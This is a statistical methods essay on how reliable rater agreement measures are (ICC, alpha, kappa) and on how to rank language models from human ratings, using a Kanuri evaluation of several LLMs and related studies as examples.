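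When linguists are drawn with replacement from a pool of ten, any two draws have a 10% chance of being the same person. A sample of six contains at least one repeated linguist 85% of the time, and a sample of five 70% of the time. Repeats are a normal part of resampling for a confidence interval, but they inflate an ICC because the formula treats the copies as different people who agree perfectly.

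The effect can be large. Suppose, as an extreme case, that ten equally lenient linguists scored every sentence at random. Their true ICC would be 0, but if we repeatedly drew six of them with replacement and calculated ICC(2,6) each time, the average would be about 0.35, which is most of the way to 0.5.

If the Kanuri samples did contain repeats, a single linguist's true ICC was lower than the estimates of 1/7 and 1/6. If the linguists were equally lenient and disagreed only about particular sentences, the value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall from 1/7 to about 1/16, and reaching an ICC of 0.75 would take about 46 linguists instead of 18. If they differed mainly in leniency, the drop would be much smaller, because a repeated linguist would add little false agreement about which sentences are good. Repeated sentences would matter little in either case, because they shrink the real differences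 and the noise in about the same proportion.

The results for the OpenAI models do not show whether the researchers could draw the same linguist more than once. With ten draws, repeats alone could raise the ICC of equally lenient raters to around 0.5, and both models' ICCs were below that. But the linguists scored GPT-4o so differently that its ICC would have been low with or without repeats.

Anyone with the individual scores can avoid the problem. Ten linguists make only 210 panels of six, so a computer can calculate the ICC for every panel without including anyone twice in the same one. A simpler method is to calculate ICC(2,1) once from all ten linguists and all 100 sentences, then use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the ICC for panels of other sizes.

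## What a low intraclass correlation does and does not show

Suppose a model writes 100 sentences that are all equally bad, and ten raters give each one a 1 or a 2 at random. The ICC for the ten-rater averages is close to zero, because all the differences between those averages are noise. But the model's mean is about 1.5 with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.016$, so we can be confident that these raters consider the text bad.

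OpenAI o1's Kanuri sentences came close to this in the main evaluation by DeRenzi and colleagues. Their mean readability was 1.51, with a standard deviation of 0.64, and the linguists marked none of them as grammatical. An ICC for those sentences might well be low, but that wouldn't mean o1 writes good Kanuri.

The argument "the ICC is below 0.5, so the evaluation cannot be trusted" needs four premises:

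1. A low ICC means that the raters disagree.
2. If the scores of single sentences are unreliable, so is the comparison between models.
3. The study measured its ICC accurately.
4. An ICC below 0.5 is too low.

Each of them can be false.

### When the sentences hardly differ

An ICC can be low because the raters disagree or because the sentences are all about equally good. Here are two invented models, each with 100 sentences and three raters:

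| | Uniform text | Divided raters |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between sentences | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Variance between raters (leniency and interaction) | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| Residual variance | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| ICC(2,3) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Standard error of the model's mean | 0.13 | 1.16 |

The first mean is probably within a quarter of a point of the true value, while the second could easily be off by two points. A reader who saw only the two ICCs would think the ratings were equally good. Brennan (2021), in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, warns that reliability coefficients should almost always be reported with information about error variances.

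Each Kanuri ICC was based on only one model's sentences. GPT-4o's text was apparently all good Hausa rather than Kanuri, so each linguist had reason to give every sentence about the same score, whether low or high. GPT-4o's ICC was low both because of this and because the linguists disagreed sharply about how high that score should be. If all ten had given nearly every sentence a 1, the ICC might have been just as low despite their agreement.

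GPT-4.5's ICC was also below 0.5, but this more likely reflects disagreement among raters, because its text often switched between Kanuri and Hausa and so presumably varied in quality from sentence to sentence. The paper doesn't report the variance components needed to check this.

Statisticians call this problem restricted range, and it has misled people about the peer review of research grants. Pier and colleagues (2018) had reviewers rescore 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded. They estimated a reliability of zero, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. Other researchers later cited this as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary, even though the study included only proposals good enough to win funding.

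In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) estimated reviewer reliability for grant applications of every quality. They used 2,076 applications to the NIH and 72 to another programme, most with three reviewers each. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34 in the NIH set and 0.37 in the other, and the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.61 and 0.64. The estimate fell to zero once the researchers removed roughly the bottom 30% of applications.

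Part of that fall comes from how they chose the subsets. They ranked the proposals by the same scores they then used to calculate reliability, so some proposals were in the top group only because their reviewers happened to be generous. If scores were normally distributed and the three-reviewer reliability were 0.61 overall, the reliability of three new reviewers on the top 70% would be about 0.5, but the original scores would give an estimate of only about 0.2. A team that discards badly rated sentences and calculates an ICC from the remaining ratings would make the same mistake. This mistake does not explain the zero that Pier and colleagues found, because their reviewers were scoring proposals that others had selected.

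### Reliable model means from unreliable sentence scores

A team that wants to compare models doesn't need to know which of a model's sentences is best. It needs a coefficient that treats differences between models as real and everything else as error:

$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{interaction}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{sentence}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{residual}}}{nk}}$$

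Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance of the models' true means. Given enough models, this coefficient is the correlation we would expect between the study's model means and those from a repeat of the study with new raters and sentences.

Take the earlier invented variances of 0.5 for leniency, 0.3 for the interaction and 1.0 for the residual. Suppose that the models differ substantially ($V_{\text{model}} = 0.5$) but each writes sentences of nearly constant quality ($V_{\text{sentence}} = 0.1$). With three raters and 100 sentences per model, the coefficient is

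$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.1 + 0.001 + 0.003} \approx 0.83$$

while the ICC(2,3) for one model's sentences is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 1.8/3} \approx 0.14$$

The raters can barely tell one model's sentences apart, but they can tell the models apart quite well.

Leniency matters only if the team compares each mean with a fixed standard such as 5.0. The team would then have to add $V_{\text{leniency}}/k$ to the error, and the coefficient would fall to 0.65.

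The ICC also depends on whether the researchers calculate it separately for each model or pool all the models' sentences. When they pool the sentences, differences between models count as real differences between sentences. In this example, pooling would raise the real variance from 0.1 to 0.6 and the ICC(2,3) from 0.14 to about 0.50, the threshold for "moderate" reliability, even though the ratings are the same.

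Researchers can estimate the reliability of model means from ratings they already have. With separate sentences for each model, the formula is

$$\frac{MS_{\text{models}} - MS_{\text{interaction}} - MS_{\text{sentences}} + MS_{\text{residual}}}{MS_{\text{models}}}$$

Social scientists often describe schools or organisations by the average of their members' scores, which raises the same question of how reliable the averages are. *Estimating the Reliability of Aggregate-Level Variables Based on Individual-Level Characteristics* uses generalizability theory to estimate this reliability without extra data, and notes that researchers seldom try to do so.

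Restricted range can lower this coefficient too. If the models' true means had a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the coefficient would be 0.32 with the same raters, and a team could raise it again by including one very poor model. The coefficient is also hard to estimate from a handful of models. With four, the true $V_{\text{model}}$ could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 14 times the estimate, even if the raters made no errors. The standard error of a difference between two models is usually more informative because it doesn't depend on which other models the team included.

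### A high ICC with an unreliable ranking

Suppose the same three raters score models that write a mixture of excellent and terrible sentences but are almost equally good on average. The variance between sentences is 4 and the variance between models is 0.02. The raters behave as before, so the variances for leniency, interaction and residual stay the same.

| | Uniform sentences, different models | Varied sentences, similar models |
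|---|---|---|
| $V_{\text{model}}$ | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| $V_{\text{sentence}}$ | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| ICC(2,3) for one model's sentences | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Reliability of the model means | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Standard error of a model's mean, without leniency | 0.32 | 0.38 |

An ICC of 0.87 is high enough to filter out bad sentences, but the ranking of the models would be mostly due to chance. The standard errors are nearly the same in both columns, so the change in the two coefficients comes almost entirely from the text.

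Averages over groups are not always more reliable than individual scores, though people often assume they are. Brennan (1993) showed this in *Some Measurement Characteristics of Aggregated Versus Individual Scores*, using generalizability theory and examples from course evaluations and performance tests. In Sadab and Sakhawat's Bangla emoji ratings, the interaction alone could explain the differences between the models' means, so the estimated reliability of those means is zero.

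A study can also have a very high ICC without being able to rank models. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100 and reports an ICC(2,*k*) of 0.996. The ICC for a single annotator would have been about 0.97, which is extraordinary for human ratings. The answers covered five kinds of task, from mathematics to writing, which probably widened the range of quality. But one small GPT-2 model wrote all of them, so the 0.996 does not show how well the annotators would have agreed on the gap between two models.

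### Three raters and any number of sentences

Rating more sentences can't make up for having too few raters when a study estimates how much raters differ in leniency. With three raters, that estimate has only two degrees of freedom, meaning two independent comparisons.

For example, suppose three raters score an unlimited number of sentences, and the estimated variances are 1.0 for sentences, 0.8 for raters and 1.0 for the residual. The estimated ICC(2,3) is 0.63. If raters' average scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the rater variance runs from 0.22 to 32, which gives an interval for the ICC of 0.08 to 0.71. With ten raters and the same estimated variances, the ICC(2,10) would be 0.85, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.88.

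Simulations with realistic numbers of items give similarly wide intervals. In *Comparison of confidence interval methods for an intra-class correlation coefficient (ICC)*, Ionan, Polley and colleagues (2014) simulated laboratories that each measured the same samples, the same statistical design as raters scoring the same sentences. The true ICC of a single measurement was 0.70. They compared two methods designed for this problem, the "generalized" and "modified large sample" intervals, with a general-purpose Bayesian method that assumed little in advance. All three methods are meant to produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time.

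| Raters and items | Data | Coverage, two specialised methods | Average width | Coverage, Bayesian method | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 48 | Normal | 94–97% | 0.37–0.76 | 85–93% | 0.68–0.83 |
| 6 and 96 | Normal | 94–96% | 0.16–0.53 | 93–96% | 0.17–0.57 |
| 3 and 48 | Strongly skewed | 87–93% | 0.42–0.73 | 81–85% | 0.70–0.82 |

The intervals were widest when nearly all the error came from differences between raters. With an interval 0.76 wide, readers can't tell a poor panel from an excellent one. Skewed data made coverage worse, and a standard normality test failed to flag more than half of the strongly skewed datasets. Kanuri scores that cluster at 1 with a few near 7 are much further from normal than anything in this table.

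Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, compared seven methods of calculating confidence intervals with two, three, five and eight raters, for true ICCs of 0.7 to 0.9. The generalized interval contained the true ICC 94% to 96% of the time in every case. With two raters who differed a lot in leniency, four of the other methods did so less than 70% of the time. When the variance between raters was at least as large as the residual variance and the ICC was 0.7, no method produced an interval narrower than 0.2. With five raters and twice as much rater variance as residual variance, the generalized interval would still be 0.42 wide however many items were rated. Mondal and colleagues released a free app that calculates these intervals and limits, so a team can check before collecting any ratings whether its planned number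 of raters could give a useful ICC.

Intervals for the ICC look more reliable in simulations that leave out differences in rater leniency. *How many athletes are enough* simulated sports tests with two trials per person and found that intervals for ICC(2,1) had the correct coverage at every sample size. It assumed no systematic shift between the two trials, which is like assuming that two raters are equally strict.

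A study with few raters can even report an ICC of exactly zero when the true value is higher. Maximum-likelihood programs, including lme4 with its default settings, don't allow negative variances. If the sentences' averages differ less than expected from noise alone, the program sets the variance between sentences to zero. Erosheva and colleagues show that this can easily happen with three reviewers per proposal and a small but real difference between proposals. Their Bayesian estimates were never exactly zero, but Bayesian intervals can be unreliable with only three raters, as the table shows.

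### Where the 0.5 cutoff comes from

DeRenzi and colleagues took their threshold of 0.5 from Koo and Li's *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (2016), which appeared in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine* and advises clinical researchers. Koo and Li present their reliability bands as a rule of thumb, citing a textbook by Portney and Watkins, and do not argue for the particular numbers.

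Koo and Li are more cautious about interpreting ICC values than many people who cite them. They write that there are "no standard values for acceptable reliability using ICC" and that a low value can result from too little variation between subjects, too few subjects or too few raters. They suggest their reliability bands for studies with at least 30 varied subjects and at least three raters. A sample of 100 uniformly good Hausa sentences would be large enough but would not have the variation these bands require.

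Koo and Li also recommend judging reliability by the 95% interval, not the estimate. In one of their examples, the estimate of 0.93 would be "excellent" alone, but they call the reliability "good" to "excellent" because the interval runs from 0.88 to 0.97. The Kanuri thresholds are instead based on mean ICCs. By Koo and Li's rule, a single study with six raters, 50 sentences and a consistency ICC of 0.5 would have "poor" to "moderate" reliability, since the interval given earlier is 0.25 to 0.69.

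Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. Erosheva and colleagues use bands that Cicchetti proposed in 1994 for psychological assessment:

| ICC | Koo and Li | Cicchetti |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Poor | Fair |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Moderate | Fair |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | Moderate | Good |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | Good | Excellent |
| Above 0.9 | Excellent | Excellent |

The three-reviewer reliability of 0.61 for NIH proposals is "good" by Cicchetti's cutoffs and "moderate" by Koo and Li's. The choice of cutoffs would also have changed the Kanuri recommendation. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take about four linguists to raise the reliability of ratings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences above "poor" by Cicchetti's cutoffs, instead of the six needed by Koo and Li's.

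An intraclass correlation of 0.5 has no special significance, and Ionan and colleagues point out that no rule defines good reproducibility in all cases. How much error a team can tolerate depends on how it will use the scores. In the example above, the average of three raters has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.8/3} \approx 0.77$ points for one sentence. That may be precise enough to discard complete gibberish, but it is clearly inadequate for separating a 5 from a 5.5.

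### Krippendorff's alpha and weighted kappa

Many language technology papers report a different coefficient. Krippendorff's alpha is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

where $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average disagreement between two scores for the same sentence, and $D_{\text{expected}}$ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the dataset. For a scale from 1 to 7, researchers can weight each disagreement by its distance, so that a 1 against a 4 counts as worse than a 1 against a 2. Weighted kappa follows the same idea for two raters, but calculates the expected disagreement from how often each of them uses each score.

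For the twelve scores in the previous section's worked example, with squared distances as weights, alpha is 0.08. Weighted kappa is 0.40 for raters A and C, 0.40 for B and C, and 0 for A and B, an average of 0.27. The ICC(2,1) was 0.23. These coefficients all describe a single rater, so comparing them with the 0.47 for the average of three raters would be misleading. Alpha is lower than the ICC(2,1) because it ignores who gave each score. With squared distances, it is close to the ICC(1,1), which is 0.10 here.

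Restricted range also affects alpha and kappa. If two raters independently give 95% of sentences a 1 and the rest a 2, they agree on about 90% of the sentences, but both coefficients are close to zero because the raters would agree that often by chance. In 2017, Pier and colleagues published an alpha of 0.08 for 25 funded grant proposals, a year before their estimate of zero by another method. Alpha is undefined for the question of whether o1's Kanuri sentences were grammatical. The linguists agreed perfectly, always answering no, so the expected disagreement is zero and the formula divides by zero.

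Alpha is practical because it works when some raters skip some sentences and has a version for yes/no questions. But Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, point out that it indicates reliability only if the raters are interchangeable and follow the same instructions. They add that it treats all variation between raters as bad, although people can legitimately differ about how readable a text is. It also cannot detect an error that all the raters share. If all ten Kanuri linguists had mistaken the task for rating Hausa, and GPT-4o's sentences had differed enough in quality, alpha could still have been high.

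## When ratings are reliable enough to rank models

Whether one model writes better Kanuri than another is judged by the difference between their mean ratings. That judgment can be right even if both means are wrong, for example because the whole panel is too generous. A ranking of several models combines these judgments for every pair, so it requires a confidence interval for each difference. Comparing the intervals for the separate means doesn't provide one.

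### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists treating overlap as a sign of no significant difference among the common misreadings of confidence intervals.

Requiring that two models' 95% intervals not overlap is too strict even when different people rate each model. If both means have the same standard error, their intervals stop overlapping once the means are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But the difference is already significant at $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.77$ standard errors, because two independent errors are rarely both extreme in opposite directions. In simulations with independent samples, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking whether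 84% intervals overlap came closest to a test with a 5% error rate.

When the same people rate both models, the rule is much further off. Here are the mean scores that five invented raters gave two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Rater 2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Rater 3 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Rater 4 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Rater 5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
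| **Mean** | **4.4** | **3.8** | **0.6** |
| 95% t interval | 3.2 to 5.6 | 2.9 to 4.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

The intervals for the two means overlap so much that each contains the other model's mean. Yet all five raters prefer model 1, and the interval for the difference is well above zero. The separate intervals are wide because some raters are more lenient than others, but these differences cancel out when we subtract each rater's score for one model from their score for the other.

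Cumming and Finch (2005), in *Inference by Eye*, advise readers of graphs to look for error bars on the effect they care about, which here is the difference between two systems' scores. They offer guidelines on overlap only for the means of independent groups. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, had native speakers compare synthetic speech in ten Indian languages, and ranked one system above another only if its interval lay entirely above the other's. They put two systems with scores of 1056.28 ± 2 and 1050.83 ± 3 in joint second place. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the difference of 5.45 would have a margin of about $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} = 3.6$, or at most 4.3 allowing for rounding, so a direct test would have separated them. However, the researchers seem to have resampled single judgments instead of raters, which probably made all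 the intervals too narrow and the systems too easy to separate. This works against the strictness of the overlap rule, and the published table doesn't show which has the larger effect.

### An interval for the difference

The calculation for two models takes three steps:

1. For each rater, subtract the mean score for model 2 from the mean score for model 1.
2. Average these *k* differences to get $\bar{d}$, and calculate their standard deviation, $s_d$.
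3. The interval is $\bar{d} \pm t_{k-1}\, s_d/\sqrt{k}$, with the same values of *t* as before.

In the example, $s_d$ is 0.25, so the standard error of the difference is 0.11. Treating the two columns as ratings from separate panels would have given a standard error of 0.53.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same kind of subtraction for automatic tests in which two models answer the same questions. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of *r*, pairing them reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction *r*. Miller suggests reporting the difference, its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation for every pair of models. In a rating study, a team can pair scores by rater if every rater rates both models. It can also pair them by sentence if the models translated the same source text, but this was not possible in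 the Kanuri experiment because each model wrote its own sentences.

This interval allows for a new panel of raters but not for new sentences. To include the error from the choice of sentences, average the raters' scores for each sentence, calculate the standard deviation of those averages for each model ($s_1$ and $s_2$), and use

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{s_d^2}{k} + \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}$$

If the models translated the same source sentences, the variance of the sentence-by-sentence differences replaces $s_1^2 + s_2^2$. The formula counts the residual twice, but with three raters, 100 sentences per model and the variances invented earlier, this raises the standard error only from 0.476 to 0.483.

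Suppose the five raters each read 100 sentences per model, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both 1. The standard error rises from 0.11 to 0.18, and the interval becomes 0.1 to 1.1. This interval is somewhat cautious, because $t_{k-1}$ is meant for an error estimated from only *k* numbers, and most of the error here is estimated from 200 sentences.

With ten or more raters, the team can instead use the pigeonhole bootstrap. Owen expects a bootstrap that works for a mean to work for a difference between means too. For each resample, the team should draw one set of raters for both models, draw each model's sentences separately, and record the difference between the means. If the team drew new raters for the second model, differences in leniency between the two sets of raters would affect the result. With few raters, the bootstrap interval is too narrow for the same reasons as the one for a single mean.

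### How many raters have to agree

The t interval assumes that the raters' differences are roughly normally distributed, which can't be checked with only five raters. The sign test avoids this assumption by counting only how many raters prefer each model. If raters in general were evenly split, five random raters would all prefer the same model with a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the sign test needs at least six raters to show a significant difference.

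| Raters | Split | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 7 to 1 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 8 to 2 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 7 to 3 | 0.34 |

With the customary three raters, a sign test that counts each rater once can't give a significant result, however many sentences they rate. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the differences by size, but its smallest possible p-value is the same.

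The five raters in the example are unanimous, so the sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, while a t test on the same differences gives about 0.006. The t test's p-value is lower because the five differences are similar in size and the test assumes a normal distribution. A team with five raters has to decide whether to accept that assumption, which is reasonable for mild differences in taste but clearly wrong for GPT-4o in Kanuri.

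In Kanuri, GPT-4o lost to each of the other models by seven linguists' votes to three. The p-value for each comparison is 0.34, meaning that if linguists overall were evenly divided, about a third of studies with ten linguists would produce a split at least this uneven. The votes are therefore weak evidence about which model most linguists would prefer, but they don't show that GPT-4o writes Kanuri as well as the others.

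Like the t interval, the sign test treats the raters as a random sample. It also ignores how large the differences are. If four raters prefer model A by 0.1 points and a fifth prefers model B by 3 points, the sign test counts four votes to one for A, even though B has the higher mean rating.

For GPT-4o, using the sizes doesn't help much. In the earlier reconstruction of the linguists' means, the standard error for ten linguists is about 0.75. Even against a model that every linguist scored identically, GPT-4o's mean would have to differ by more than 1.7 points for the difference to be significant.

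### Six comparisons among four models

Comparing every pair of four models takes six tests. If all four models were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%. The tests aren't independent, because each model appears in three of them. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and got at least one false positive in 19% of 2,000 runs.

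The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With six pairs, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0083. The correction reduced the false positives in the simulation to 4%.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's and can find more differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.002, 0.009, 0.011, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, Bonferroni's method finds one significant difference and Holm's finds three.

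Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it harder to separate models with a small panel. Under the sign test, six unanimous raters are enough for a single pair of models, but it takes eight to pass the Bonferroni threshold for six comparisons. A panel of ten linguists would also have to be unanimous, since a nine-to-one split gives p = 0.021, above the threshold of 0.0083. The *t* multiplier for confidence intervals rises from 2.26 to 3.36 with ten raters, from 2.78 to 4.85 with five, and from 4.30 to 10.9 with three.

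In a test on real data, Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three was borderline, because another reasonable method of analysis gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

Mandujano Reyes also recommends testing for any difference among the models before comparing pairs. That test treats only the residual as noise, which is suitable for exam questions with an answer key. In a rating study, the noise should also include the rater-by-model interaction. Including it raised the p-value from a tiny number to 0.76 in the Bangla emoji ratings.

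A team can skip the correction if it chose a single comparison before seeing any scores, such as a new model against the one it already uses. But if it looks at all six gaps and tests only the largest, it has in effect made six comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, therefore applies Holm's method to every pair, including those the user doesn't plan to report.

### Stable ranking probability

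Another approach is to measure how often a repeat of the study would give the same ranking. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) does this for machine translation. It defines stable ranking probability (SRP) for a set of studies that use the same method. A pair of studies passes if every significant difference between systems in one study has the same direction in the other, even if it is not significant there. SRP is the share of pairs that pass, with each pair checked in both directions.

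For example, suppose one study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. A repeat of the study must rank A above B and C above D, but it can rank B and C in either order. The standard is strict because a single reversal among dozens of significant differences counts as a failure. Riley and colleagues also tried about a dozen other measures, including Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ordered alike minus the share ordered differently. All led to the same advice, but the values of measures such as tau hardly varied because they mostly reflected obvious differences between good and bad systems.

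A study that finds no significant differences always counts as stable under SRP, because it has no findings that a repeat could contradict. A method too weak to detect any differences would therefore get a perfect score. Anyone who reports SRP should also report how many significant differences the studies found.

The data came from seven professional translators for English to German and six for English to Chinese, all of whom regularly do this work. They marked errors in the output of 15 German and 13 Chinese systems on 181 documents. A human translation counted as one of the systems in each language. A formula turned the type and severity of each error into a score. Three translators rated every document, for a total of nearly 140,000 ratings of segments, which are usually single sentences.

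Riley and colleagues used these ratings to simulate smaller studies. Each simulation chose some of the documents, assigned their translations to raters under a particular set of rules, calculated the systems' means and tested the differences for significance. Repeating this, usually 250 times, gave an SRP for each set of rules. The comparisons led to these recommendations:

- Give all systems' translations of a document to the same rater. Compared with assigning translations freely, this roughly doubled stability for German. Giving each rater equally many translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less.
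- Share the work equally among raters. The evidence was mixed, since equal shares were more stable for German and very unequal shares were more stable for Chinese.
- Have each translation rated once. With the same total number of ratings, single ratings of more documents were consistently more stable than double ratings of half as many.
- Perhaps standardise each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This helped most in studies that ignored the other advice.

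Chinese was an exception because its raters disagreed about single documents but largely agreed about the systems overall. For a single document, two raters' rankings of the Chinese systems had an average tau of only 0.29, meaning they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Over all the documents they shared, the tau was 0.85, or about 93% of pairs. (The German taus were 0.40 and 0.69.) Any one of the Chinese raters would therefore reach much the same ranking after reading enough documents, but splitting the documents among three raters gave each of them a smaller and noisier sample.

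These simulations probably overestimate how closely repeated studies would agree if each used new raters. Most of them compared studies of the same documents, and each document had only three raters to choose from. If a simulation picks one of the three at random for each document, two simulated studies use the same person's ratings for about a third of the documents.

### Does the advice hold for untrained raters?

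Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may apply less to non-expert raters. Their translators seemed to differ mostly in how harshly they rated, with some marking an error as major when others marked it as minor. Raters in a low-resource language may also differ in how well they read the language or in what they think the task is.

Giving the same rater all outputs for one input should help any panel, because it removes differences in rater leniency and input difficulty from the comparison between models. When models write freely, they share no input, so the closest substitute is to give each rater the same number of sentences from every model. A team could also match sentences by theme, but this would probably help little, since DeRenzi and colleagues often found no significant differences between themes.

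Dividing the ratings equally among raters matters more when the raters disagree about the models. If two studies each relied on one independently chosen Kanuri linguist for nearly all the ratings, they would contradict each other about GPT-4o 42% of the time.

The advice to rate each item once also survives, if the aim is only to rank models and all raters take an equal share of every model's sentences. For a fixed number of raters and ratings, spreading the ratings over more sentences reduces the error from the choice of sentences and leaves the rest unchanged. The earlier invented variances give these standard errors for a difference between two models, each with 300 ratings:

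| Raters | Sentences per model | Ratings per sentence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 50 | 6 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 300 | 1 | 0.34 |

One rating per sentence is slightly better in both cases, but doubling the number of raters helps far more. It would be a serious mistake to read the advice as "one rater is enough". Single ratings also have a cost that the table leaves out. If no two people read the same sentence, the team can't tell whether a strange score comes from the sentence or the rater. Some overlap is worth paying for when nobody has worked with the raters before. (Studies that recommend many ratings per item mostly want a reliable score for each sentence.)

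The speech study by Anand and colleagues gives some idea of how many native speakers a ranking may need. Its 1,915 raters were not professional translators, but they had passed a listening test and received training. The researchers compared rankings from smaller groups of these raters with the ranking from all of them, aiming for a rank correlation of at least 0.95. Reaching that level took about 200 raters for five systems and about 100 for seven. With 200 raters, they needed roughly 1,000 sentences for five or seven systems and 500 for three.

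The cutoff may explain why seven systems needed fewer raters than five. Swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation to 0.90 with five systems but only to 0.96 with seven, so a ranking of seven can contain a mistake and still pass. The raters also covered ten languages, so a group of 200, if spread evenly, had about 20 people per language, which is closer to what a low-resource project might find. But they chose between pairs of recordings, which is a different task from scoring sentences from 1 to 7.

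### Ranking stability with fewer annotators

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) defines stability more directly, as the average Kendall's tau between the ranking of models based on all raters and the ranking based on a random subset of them. A value of 1 means that leaving raters out never changes the order.

The STABLEVAL method tries to improve stability by estimating how each annotator makes mistakes. It assumes that every response has a true quality level, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and estimates how likely each annotator is to give each label to responses at each level. It then calculates how likely each level is for a response and awards partial credit accordingly. For example, if a response has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being partly correct, and partly correct responses earn half credit, it gets 0.8. A model's score is its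 average credit.

The researchers compared this method with a majority vote and with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates annotators' errors in a similar way but then assigns each response a single label. On the real datasets, they measured how much each model's rank varied between subsets of annotators, so lower numbers mean more stable rankings.

| Dataset | Annotators | Models | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
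|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 65 | 6 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 169 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 2 | 6 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL helped with MT-Bench, where annotators often disagreed. The two datasets with perfect stability are weak evidence about ranking, because each has only two models, which were far apart. MSLR is most like a low-resource study, with two annotators and four to eight summaries per model, and STABLEVAL was less stable on it than a simple majority vote. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates can be unreliable with very few annotators or labels, so a team with two or three raters has little reason to use it.

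The method would also work poorly on the Kanuri ratings, even with ten linguists, because it assumes that an annotator makes the same kinds of mistakes whichever model wrote the text. It therefore cannot account for a linguist who judges three models normally but misjudges a fourth.

A stable ranking also isn't necessarily accurate, since sorting models alphabetically would give the same order every time. Stability depends heavily on near-ties. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored 0.847 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.840, and the two changed places when the researchers counted ties as wins. A method that always put them in the same order would look more stable, but it would be more honest to report that the ratings don't show which model is better.

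A team with ten raters can split them into two panels of five and rank the models separately with each panel, which is a stricter check than leaving some raters out. Repeating this for all 126 possible splits shows how often two studies with no raters in common would disagree on the ranking.

### Rank, report a tie, or collect more ratings

Before collecting ratings, the team should choose the smallest difference that would matter to it, for example half a point. It can then calculate an interval for each difference, corrected for the number of pairs, and decide as follows:

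| Interval for the difference | What to report |
|---|---|
| Doesn't include zero | One model ranks above the other |
| Includes zero but stays within half a point of it | A tie |
| Includes zero and extends further than half a point | Undecided, so collect more ratings |

If an interval runs from 0.1 to 0.3, the difference is real but too small to matter, and the team should report both facts.

Researchers often confuse a tie with an undecided result. When a difference isn't significant, it may be close to zero, or the study may have been too small to measure it. With three raters and the invented variances, the interval typically extends about two points on either side of the estimate even before any correction, so such a study could almost never establish a tie.

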